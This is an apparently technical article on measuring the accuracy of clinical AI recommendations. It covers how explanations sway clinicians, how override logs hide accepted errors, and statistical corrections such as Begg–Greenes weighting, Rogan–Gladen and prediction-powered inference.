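An explanation multiplies the weight on the AI's recommendation by exp(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how susceptible the student is to explanations. If this factor is 2, the student's belief in B rises to 90%. The calculation is the same whether B is right or wrong, so if explanations for wrong answers seem as good, on average, as explanations for right ones, persuasion helps when B is right and does harm when B is wrong.

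The researchers assume this equality. The experiment varied the presence of an explanation, not its quality, so it shows that a1 and a0 can change when an explanation is added. A threshold depends on whether they also change between an explanation that scores 0.6 and one that scores 0.8. If wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations, as Kayser and colleagues found for radiology, the equality does not hold and the harm should be smaller.

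Explanations also account for only part of the students' excess trust. The researchers calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change between each student's two sets of probabilities. With explanations, students behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, still above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. The excess trust without explanations is closer to automation bias or anchoring than to persuasion.

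### Probabilities, confidence and skill

In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations reduced accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it gave a single answer. The researchers conclude that probabilities make the problem worse. Showing probabilities with the advice is nevertheless a common proposal for making people more careful. In an account published by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested it as a remedy for automation bias.

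Probabilities look better when judged by accuracy levels. With explanations, students who saw wrong advice put 11.6% on the right answer if the advice included probabilities and 7.3% if it did not. Without explanations, the figures were 18.2% and 10.4%. Probabilities therefore protected students somewhat from wrong advice, but explanations reduced that protection. However, students followed right advice a little less when it came with probabilities.

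The researchers considered explaining only the advice in which the AI was most confident. About half the cases passed their confidence cut-off, and the AI was right in 74.4% of them, compared with 73.4% overall. Showing only those recommendations would have withheld nearly half of the AI's advice while barely reducing the error rate among the recommendations shown.

Skill did not protect students from persuasion. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 10.0 points among the quarter of students with the best initial answers and by 2.6 points among the weakest quarter. The drop was larger for the strongest students mainly because they started with more correct answers, and they were still more accurate than the others when the advice was wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but it complicates the proposal by Singh and colleagues to give skilled clinicians' responses more weight,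 because a persuasive rationale may reduce the value of those responses.

The participants were students, although the paper often calls them physicians. They answered exam questions with one right option, without examining a patient, and saw advice from one model. They stated probabilities instead of accepting or overriding an order. The researchers also promised to reveal the right answer after each question, so students could learn how often the AI was wrong, which clinicians often can't. The researchers think busy clinicians would be more susceptible than students, but experienced clinicians know more, and this experiment can't show which matters more.

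### Experiments with practising clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a similar comparison with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the advice drawn on the X-ray.

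| Advice | Change from the 73.0% baseline, no explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations did not clearly change how far clinicians followed the biased model. The difference was 2.3 points in favour of explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The clinicians had visible reason for suspicion, since the images showed the biased models attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

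The X-ray study's results differ from those of Khanna and colleagues, who found that explanations made wrong advice more harmful. This may be because a written rationale gives reasons to accept the answer, while a highlighted image only marks the regions the model used. Developers who score written rationales should therefore be cautious about drawing reassurance from the X-ray study. The two experiments also differ in participants, task and type of error, so the type of explanation may not be the cause.

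The kind of error the AI makes also matters. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammogram cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks and scores suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also inspected these images slightly less closely. On 14 cancer-free cases the AI wrongly marked, their specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

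Readers tended to agree with the AI when it missed a cancer but not when it raised a false alarm. A mark gives the reader something to check, while a missed cancer leaves nothing to examine. In one example, two of the marks had suspicion scores of only 35%, which may have led readers to think the evidence was weak. If most of a system's errors are omissions, a log will contain few overrides however many errors there are, and no explanation score will flag the omissions, because the system doesn't explain findings it never made.

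Training in the use of AI might reduce such effects. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their comparison of trained physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. Both groups can decide whether to use the model. This design can measure how much wrong advice harms physicians who have learned about its risks, but it can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the answer, because no group sees the same wrong answers without reasons.

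### Explanations that helped

Explanations can improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and with the prediction plus an explanation. Adding the explanation raised their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The average gain could come from dermatologists rejecting more wrong advice, accepting more right advice, or both, but only rejecting more wrong advice would lower a0.

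Other studies have found that explanations add almost no benefit beyond that of the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%, and the last increase was not statistically significant.

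The clearest sign that an explanation's design can help clinicians reject wrong advice comes from a small study of sepsis risk. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), 17 clinicians used two interfaces to the same prediction system. The "explanatory" interface gave a fixed summary of the most important features with a clinical interpretation. The "exploratory" one let clinicians query the model interactively. Each clinician judged three patients with each interface, and one prediction in each set of three was wrong.

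Clinicians resisted the wrong prediction 65% of the time with the fixed summary and 47% of the time with the interactive tool. Clinicians with intensive care experience resisted it 86% of the time with either explanation. The others resisted it 50% of the time with the summary and 20% of the time with the interactive tool. These percentages fit a split of seven experienced clinicians and ten others, which would mean the whole difference comes from three people. Every condition included an explanation, so the fixed summary may have misled clinicians less rather than helped them.

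The study's average accuracy figures concealed the effect of the AI's errors. After seeing the AI's output, clinicians were right in 72.5% of cases with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive tool, so the interactive tool looked slightly better even though clinicians resisted errors less when using it. With both interfaces, accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong. The largest fall, 40 points, came with false alarms in the interactive tool. Because two of every three predictions were right, gains on those could offset the losses. For example, a 15-point rise on each of two cases cancels a 30-point fall on a third.

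Clinicians' confidence also rose with the interactive tool, from 3.29 to 3.67, without a matching gain in accuracy. Fredriksdotter and colleagues conclude that the risk was not visible in average accuracy. It would be even harder to see in a log of agreement, where following a wrong prediction counts as a success.

### Acceptance without a check on correctness

Some studies of explanations measure only how much clinicians accept the AI's advice. A 2025 comparison in *npj Digital Medicine* gave clinicians an AI's result alone, the result with SHAP values (numbers that divide a prediction among the features behind it), and the result with SHAP values and a written clinical interpretation. The main measure of acceptance was the *weight of advice*, which is how far a clinician moves from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A clinician who first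 estimates 2, sees the AI's estimate of 6, and settles on 5 has a weight of 0.75.

| Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP values | With SHAP values and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Trust, satisfaction and ratings of usability rose too. None of these measures compares the advice with a correct answer, so the results show that clinicians moved further towards the AI's advice, but not whether they should have.

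This comparison has three levels of explanation, while the experiment in Wuhan had two, so in that respect it is closer to the problem of setting a threshold. A rubric that rewards clinical interpretation would score the third level highest, and clinicians would agree with it most. But an interpretation written after the model has produced its result can't make that result more accurate. Faculty physicians were the least influenced by the result alone, but once they saw the interpretation, they were influenced about as much as the residents. A developer therefore could not have relied on senior staff in this group to resist persuasion, although the change among fellows was not statistically significant.

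Even a study with known correct answers may test only cases in which the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* did this, a limitation that its authors acknowledge. Such a study can measure a gain in a1, the rate of agreement with correct advice, but it can't measure a0, the rate of agreement with wrong advice. A clinic where 10% of the advice is wrong needs both rates.

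Research outside medicine has tested whether highly rated explanations are useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, explain forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In earlier work, explanations by these models had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Both models then acted as judges in five tasks. In the first, they estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the forecasting model's data and SHAP values, and 39.2% when they also had the explanation.

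Across 2,730 judgements, explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they raised the judges' confidence. A control with uninformative text suggested that confidence rose because text was present, regardless of its content. When the researchers fed the forecasting model unusual data, explanations made the judges worse at noticing that the forecast was unreliable.

No people took part in these tasks, and language models may respond to text differently from clinicians. All the explanations were of high quality, so the study can't show whether a score of 4.5 indicates a better forecast than a score of 3. It does show that explanations can score well on a quality rubric without helping a reader spot errors. Lukassen and colleagues recommend testing explanations on the tasks they are supposed to support.

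### Recording the clinician's judgement first

In most of these experiments, participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, an experimenter playing a nurse asked intensive-care physicians to prescribe fluids and vasopressors after they had assessed a simulated patient. A hospital could do something similar by having its software prompt clinicians for a provisional diagnosis and log it before showing the AI's recommendation.

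This splits agreement into two parts. Clinicians accepted 850 of the 1,000 recommendations in the running table. The example now assumes that the software had recorded their first judgements. The new figures are invented, but they add up to the same totals.

| First judgement and response | Recommendations | AI right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already matched the AI, then accepted | 610 | 590 | 97% |
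| Differed, then accepted the AI's answer | 240 | 192 | 80% |
| Differed, then overrode the AI | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 872 | 87.2% |

The ordinary log combines the first two rows, although the clinician reached the AI's answer independently in the first and switched to it because of the AI in the second. Automation bias, anchoring or persuasion may have contributed to the switch. The AI can't have influenced the clinician's first judgement about that patient, so a more persuasive rationale can't raise the share of initial matches.

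The rate of initial matches can also differ more between right and wrong advice than the acceptance rate does. In this example, first judgements match 590 of 872 right recommendations (0.677) and 20 of 128 wrong ones (0.156). The gap is 0.52, compared with 0.366 for acceptance, so a five-point rise in accuracy would raise initial matches by 2.6 points and acceptance by 1.8. If acceptance rises with the explanation score while initial matches stay flat, a developer has good reason to suspect that the explanation text, rather than better advice, is raising acceptance.

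If clinicians have already entered a diagnosis, software can also compare it with a recommendation that the gate withholds, which gives the developer at least some evidence about cases below the threshold.

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from that of the AI's answer by showing the answer first and recording the clinician's decision after each. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* had clinicians choose a dose alone, again after seeing the AI's dose, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Changes at the second step reflect the AI's dose, and changes at the third reflect the explanation. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers replaced the explanation with a faulty one made by shuffling the features and their contributions. A clinician who is as impressed by a shuffled explanation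 as by a real one is not checking its content.

Recording a judgement before seeing the advice takes time on every case, including routine ones where the clinician would have accepted the advice at a glance. Clinicians in a hurry may enter a placeholder. Their answers also need to be structured, or the software will have to match free text, a problem that weakened the MIMIC-III study. Clinicians who commit to an answer may defend it, which would make them less likely to accept right advice as well as wrong. Urgent advice, such as a warning about a deteriorating patient, would lose much of its value if the clinician had to write an assessment before seeing it.

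In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after getting help from language models, with both rounds on the same day. As in the ear study, some answers may have changed only because the physicians considered each case twice. To measure this effect, a hospital could ask some clinicians to reconsider their answers without showing them anything new.

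Explanations can still sway people who have recorded their own judgement first. The students in Wuhan all stated their probabilities before they saw the advice. Those who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice ended up giving the right answer a probability of 35.7% if the advice came without reasons, and 21.3% if it came with them. Final agreement therefore still depends on how convincing the rationale is, although the match between the initial judgement and the advice does not.

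Initial matches don't measure correctness either. Clinicians match the AI more often on easy cases, and easy cases may also get clearer rationales, so the match rate could rise with the explanation score faster than accuracy does. A clinician who tends to make the same mistake as the model will match its wrong answers before seeing them, as in the 20 wrong matches in the table. After months of daily use, clinicians may also have learned to answer as the AI does, including its mistakes. They may also put less effort into their initial answer if they know the AI's answer will follow.

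## Correcting agreement with a sample of independently reviewed cases

Reviewing only the AI recommendations that clinicians overrode misses the errors they accepted. A hospital may still start with the overrides because clinicians have already objected to those recommendations. Suppose reviewers find that, of the 1,000 recommendations in the running table, 90 of the 150 overridden ones were right. If the team assumes that all 850 accepted recommendations were also right, it will report an accuracy of 94%. The true accuracy is 87.2%, because 68 of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

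This is verification bias, and it also makes the clinicians look better at catching errors than they are. Clinicians had overridden every wrong recommendation the team found, so a0, the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations, appears to be zero instead of 0.53.

A rule that triggers a review only when overrides rise has a similar weakness. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for supervising AI agents that coordinate care. If the override rate passes a ceiling, the system tests a new threshold in shadow mode and adopts it only after clinicians review the results. But if clinicians become more willing to accept errors, the override rate falls and never reaches the ceiling. The system also tracks near misses, which might reveal some of those errors.

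### Reviewing some of the acceptances

The team can repair its estimate by also reviewing a random 100 of the 850 acceptances. Suppose 8 of them turn out to be wrong. Accepted recommendations are then 92% right and overridden ones 60% right, and the team weights each figure by that group's share of the log:

(0.85 × 0.92) + (0.15 × 0.60) = 0.782 + 0.090 = 0.872

Without the weights, the 250 reviewed cases would give 182/250, or 72.8%, because overrides make up 60% of the reviewed cases but only 15% of the log.

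The uncertainty comes from the acceptances, because the team reviewed every override. The standard error of a proportion of 0.08 in a sample of 100 is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points. Acceptances are 85% of the log, so the standard error of the overall accuracy is 0.85 × 2.7, or 2.3 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 92%.

Begg and Greenes published this method in 1983 for diagnostic tests. Here, an override counts as a positive test for a wrong recommendation. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction assumes only the test result influences which cases get checked. Drawing randomly from the acceptances guarantees this. If the team instead reviewed acceptances that had led to a complaint or a readmission, the assumption would fail, and the weights would not correct for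 it.

The method becomes unreliable when reviewers find few errors. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway. If two of those biopsies find cancer, the corrected estimate is that the scan detects 77% of cancers. If only one does, the estimate rises to 87%, and if none does, it is 100%. The running table has the same problem:

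| Wrong among the 100 reviewed acceptances | Estimated accuracy | Estimated a0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.6% | 0.36 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 83.8% | 0.63 |

Chance alone could produce any of these counts. The accuracy estimate changes by less than 7 points across the table, but a0 changes by 27. A review large enough to measure accuracy may therefore be too small to measure how many errors clinicians let through.

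Reviewing every override is also a poor use of reviewers' time. With the same 250 reviews, the team could check about 190 acceptances and 60 overrides, both chosen at random, and the standard error would fall from 2.3 to 1.9 points.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Waiting for patient outcomes would not remove the need for a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed, the defendants with observed outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

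D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his consulting for a small-loans company. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer approved an applicant the AI would have refused, but there was no such record when the officer refused an applicant the AI would have approved, because the company made no loan. The missing scans in the first section's blood-clot example leave the same gap.

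Adjusting for what the chart contains may not be enough, because clinicians also respond to things that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for an algorithm's performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among patients with the same recorded features, chance determined whose outcome became visible. Without that assumption, the range can be wide, and in the blood-clot example it spanned 30 points.

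Lakkaraju and colleagues reduce the problem by using differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release more people and so reveal more outcomes. Similarly, some physicians may order scans for nearly everyone the AI flags. If patients are assigned to physicians more or less at random, these physicians' flagged patients can represent the rest.

Another approach is a randomised trial. D'Amour reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues proved in 2025 that a trial comparing people with and without AI assistance can measure the difference in their errors even when some outcomes are missing. The same trial gives only a range for the AI acting alone.

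Reviewers can judge a recommendation regardless of what the treating clinician did, so *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) classifies labels that people assign as independent of the decision. In a hospital, however, the clinician's decision affects the evidence available to the reviewer. If the clinician agreed and ordered a scan, the reviewer can examine it, but otherwise the reviewer has only the notes.

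The team could hide everything recorded after the recommendation appeared. All reviewers would then have comparable evidence, and none could infer the clinician's response from later orders. But they would lose the results most likely to settle the question. As a compromise, the team could ask for a judgement on the earlier record, save it, and then ask again with the later results visible. Only the first judgement is blinded, but the difference between the two shows how much the later evidence changes reviewers' judgements.

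### Applying old acceptance rates to a new log

A reviewed sample also provides estimates of both acceptance rates, a1 and a0. A developer can apply these to a later log in which nobody has reviewed anything, using the equation introduced earlier:

p = (m − a0) / (a1 − a0)

Here m is the agreement rate in the new log and p is the estimated accuracy. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

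The corrected accuracy can fall below 0% or above 100%. In the reversal described earlier, applying one score band's rates to the other gave 104%. A figure above 100% may mean that the rates don't apply, but chance can also produce one when the true accuracy is close to 100%. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, warns that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the rates entered.

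Impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, an error rate was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reset negative estimates to zero. This makes the estimates possible values but can hide that the error rates don't fit the data.

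The correction also fails when raters never object. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects, and no adjustment to a count of zero could recover them. A hospital log with no overrides is equally uninformative. With the running table's rates, the formula would give an accuracy of 128%, and the developer would need independent reviews to learn anything about the errors.

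The estimate becomes unstable as a1 and a0 get closer together. At the running table's gap of 0.366, a one-point error in agreement shifts the estimated accuracy by 2.7 points. At a gap of 0.10 it shifts by 10 points, and at zero the formula divides by zero. Lee and colleagues give the variance, which also includes the uncertainty in the two rates:

variance of p = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × a0(1 − a0)/n0 + p² × a1(1 − a1)/n1] / (a1 − a0)²

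In this formula, n is the number of recommendations in the new log, and n0 and n1 are the numbers of wrong and right recommendations in the reviewed sample. Suppose a random sample of 250 contains 32 wrong and 218 right recommendations, and the new log has 1,000 entries with 85% agreement. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from 74% to 100%. The reviewed sample's own accuracy, 218/250, has a standard error of 2.1 points.

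The correction is therefore worth using only when the sample's own accuracy is out of date. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of right answers changes, as long as the rater's response depends only on whether an answer is right. A hospital whose patients become harder to diagnose might meet that condition, although harder cases can also change a1 and a0. A new model that writes more persuasive rationales would probably violate it.

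Explanation scores raise the same difficulty within a single log. In the reversal, a developer who reviewed cases from both bands and pooled them would get a1 = 0.933 and a0 = 0.640:

| | Lower score band | Higher score band |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 91.9% |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 54.7% | 95.3% |
| Corrected with each band's own rates | 80% | 70% |

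The pooled correction changes the difference from 12 points to 41, and both are misleading. The two corrected figures still average 75%, the true overall accuracy, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. To set a threshold on the explanation score, a developer has to estimate a1 and a0 separately within each band.

Those estimates need many reviewed cases, especially wrong ones. In the higher band, the gap between the two rates is only 0.17, so each one-point error in agreement shifts the corrected figure by about 6 points. A developer with enough reviewed cases to estimate both rates in a band will usually do better to calculate accuracy in that band directly.

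### Prediction-powered inference

Agreement can still make estimates from a reviewed sample more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of checked cases with a proxy that is easy to obtain for every case. For example, a team might review 250 randomly chosen cases from a log of 10,000 recommendations with 85% agreement. Clinicians had accepted 208 of the 250 recommendations (83.2%), and reviewers judge 214 of the 250 recommendations correct (85.6%).

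1. Estimate accuracy from the proxy in the whole log, which gives 85.0%.
2. Measure the proxy's error in the reviewed sample. Agreement was 83.2% and accuracy 85.6%, so agreement was 2.4 points too low.
3. Subtract that error from the first estimate. Subtracting −2.4 points gives 87.4%.

The method can be used even if agreement is a poor measure of correctness, because the reviewed cases show how far clinicians accept too much or too little. It can also be used if a1 and a0 vary.

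With a weak proxy, however, subtracting the whole error can make the estimate less precise. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the proxy by a factor λ:

accuracy = accuracy in the sample + λ × (agreement in the log − agreement in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the three steps above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the log. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the proxy is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the reviewed cases alone. For a yes-or-no proxy and a large log, the best λ is the accuracy of accepted recommendations minus the accuracy of overridden ones. If 190 of the 208 accepted recommendations here were right, and 24 of the 42 overridden ones, the best λ would be about 0.34.

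| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed cases alone | 85.6% | 2.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 87.4% | 2.6 points |
| Scaled correction (λ = 0.34) | 86.2% | 2.1 points |

The scaled estimate equals the one from Begg and Greenes's weights because both adjust for overrides being slightly more common in the sample than in the log.

The gain is small because agreement is a weak predictor of correctness. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the proxy reduces the number of reviews needed by a fraction R², the proportion of the variation in correctness that it explains. In the running table R² is 0.12, so about 220 reviews would be needed instead of 250. If the software also logged clinicians' first judgements, as in the example in the previous section, R² would be 0.16 and about 210 reviews would be needed.

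The reviewed cases must come from the same population as the log, and each case must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. This excludes cases chosen because they caught someone's attention and samples from last year's model. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates can be biased when the reviewed cases differ from the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when accuracy changes but not when acceptance rates change, whereas prediction-powered inference works with any acceptance rates but needs reviews from the current population.

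Cases need not all have the same chance of being selected for review. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to monitoring healthcare AI after deployment, where clinicians' chart reviews are expensive. The procedure chooses which of several predictive models to use for each case, and sends a case for review more often when the models' predictions are likely to be far off. It then divides each correction by that case's chance of selection. In the first example of this section, each acceptance had a 100 in 850 chance of review, so each reviewed acceptance represents 8.5 acceptances.

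Brawand and colleagues' confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method with one model, on three healthcare monitoring tasks and synthetic data, when the budget was in the range where choosing between models matters. They used models' predictions as the proxy rather than clinicians' approvals, so the gain may not carry over to clinician agreement.

For a gate, the population to sample from includes the recommendations it withholds. Clinicians never respond to these, so there is no agreement data for them, but reviewers can still judge them. If the team samples only from the log of responses, the sample excludes withheld recommendations, and the team can't use it to estimate how many correct ones the gate withholds.

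A developer needs an estimate for each score band, but each band may have only a few dozen reviewed cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) addresses this kind of shortage by borrowing information across related tasks, much as survey statisticians do for small districts. Borrowing across score bands is riskier because it pulls their estimates towards each other or towards a shared pattern, when the developer is trying to find out whether the bands differ and in which direction.

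### Inserting cases with known errors

Measuring a0 by reviewing randomly selected cases takes many reviews. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 wrong recommendations. If 5% of the recommendations in the highest score band are wrong, a team would have to review about 1,900 recommendations from that band to find 96 wrong ones.

The team could instead insert recommendations that it knows are wrong and count how often clinicians accept them. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. Several experiments described earlier also used deliberate errors, including the wrong suggestions that Dratsch and colleagues showed to radiologists.

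Lee and colleagues study how to divide a labelling budget between right and wrong answers. They suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide the split. To estimate overall accuracy in the running table, wrong recommendations should make up about a fifth of the reviewed cases, which is not much more than the 13% in a random sample, so inserting errors would improve the accuracy estimate little. Inserted errors are more useful for testing whether a0 rises with the explanation score, which determines whether agreement can be trusted across score bands.

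Inserting errors on a live ward would put patients at risk. With a0 at 0.53, as in the running table, clinicians would accept about half of the inserted errors. The software would have to stop every resulting order and tell the clinician immediately. Even then, the clinician might already have done harm by acting outside the system, for instance by telling the patient the diagnosis. Urgent care leaves no time for such a correction. Clinicians might also reasonably resent a secret test by their employer, and they might trust correct advice less after learning about it.

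It is safer to use past cases or simulated patients, with the clinicians' consent. But clinicians who know that no patient can be harmed may check less carefully than usual, or more carefully if they suspect a test. They will also soon become suspicious if a third of the test cases are wrong, and their a0 will then be lower than on a ward where errors are rare.

The inserted errors must also resemble the errors the system makes. A randomly chosen wrong drug is easy to notice, and a rationale written to defend it may be unusually weak or unusually polished. The best source is the system's past errors, each with its original rationale and explanation score. These include only errors that somebody has discovered. Clinicians are likely to miss the undiscovered ones again, so the estimate of a0 may be too low.

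### When the reviewers are wrong

All these corrections treat the reviewers' judgement as the truth. Suppose instead that reviewers endorse 95% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of what the treating clinician did. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases in the running table, they would report an accuracy of 85.4%, less than two points below the true accuracy.

The effect on a0 is larger. The reviewers would label 146 recommendations wrong, but about 44 of those would be right. Clinicians accepted most of the 44, so a0 would appear to be 0.64 instead of 0.53. There are many more right recommendations than wrong ones, so mislabeling even a small share of the right ones adds considerably to the group labeled wrong.

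Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the 68 accepted errors reflect a habit that reviewers share with the treating clinicians, so the reviewers endorse them but make no other errors. Accuracy would then appear to be 90.6% and a0 0.36. Blinding prevents a reviewer from copying the treating clinician or the AI, but it can't remove shared habits learned in training.

Unblinded reviewers introduce another error. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing people the automated judge's verdict on the labelling form biased their labels towards it. A hospital's review form should hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a diagnosis, and should never show the treating clinician's response. Someone then has to decide whether the reviewer's diagnosis matches the AI's, preferably without knowing whether the clinician accepted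 the AI's recommendation.

Two reviewers can judge each case independently and a third can settle disagreements, but agreement between reviewers can be poor, as it was in the Kenyan clinics. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, dataset creators should document who decided on the labels and how, and highlight labels at high risk of bias, such as those left to individuals' discretion.

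Reviewers should also be able to answer "can't tell", because forcing them to choose right or wrong would hide their uncertainty without reducing it. If they judged 84 of the 100 sampled acceptances right, 6 wrong and 10 undecidable, overall accuracy could lie anywhere from 80.4% to 88.9%, before accounting for sampling error.

The corrected figure estimates how often reviewers would endorse the system's recommendations. This may differ from how often the recommendations were right for the patient, because even a careful review doesn't establish the patient's outcome. A reviewer works from the record and may endorse a drug that the treating clinician rejected because the patient had mentioned a previous bad reaction. In the Kenyan trial, patients did not clearly benefit from advice that a panel had approved.

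When outcomes are available for some patients, combining them with reviewers' judgements can create a further bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of the elbow extension test, which clinicians use to rule out fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who tested negative a follow-up call after 7 to 10 days. The researchers treated the results of both methods as the true outcome. But 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those patients to correct the results, the reliability of a negative test fell below the 97% that clinicians wanted.

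A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged accepted recommendations by whether the patient returned, but overridden ones by expert review. Patients may not return even when the diagnosis was wrong, so accepted recommendations would look better than they were. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard.

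## Estimating correctness when no case has been reviewed

When several people independently diagnose the same patients, their pattern of agreement is evidence of how often each of them is right. Accurate raters often agree with one another because they reach the same correct answer, while a careless rater often disagrees with the others. A *latent class model* treats the true answer as a hidden, or latent, category and finds the error rates that best explain the recorded answers. A developer without a reviewed sample could fit such a model in each band of explanation scores to estimate the AI's accuracy in that band.

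### Three independent raters

Suppose an AI, a clinician and an outside doctor each decide whether a patient has a certain condition. The AI is right in 90% of cases, the clinician in 80% and the outside doctor in 70%, whether or not the patient has the condition. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the AI and the clinician agree in

(0.90 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.20) = 74%

of cases. The AI and the outside doctor agree in 66%, and the clinician and the outside doctor in 62%.

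A developer who sees only these three figures can work back to the accuracies. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these is the product of the two raters' accuracies after the same treatment (0.48 = 0.8 × 0.6). Multiplying the two figures that involve the AI and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only the AI:

(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, which gives an accuracy of (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the clinician and 70% for the outside doctor, although nobody has checked any of the diagnoses.

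The calculation assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among patients with the same true status, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. It also assumes that the raters do better than chance, because three raters who were wrong as often as these are right would agree just as often. In that case, the relevant square root of 0.64 would be −0.8, and the AI would be right in 10% of cases.

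### Counting the unknowns

Most raters miss a condition and raise false alarms at different rates, so each rater adds two unknowns, and the share of patients with the condition adds one more. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of quantities the data supply:

| Raters | Unknowns | Observable quantities |
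|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
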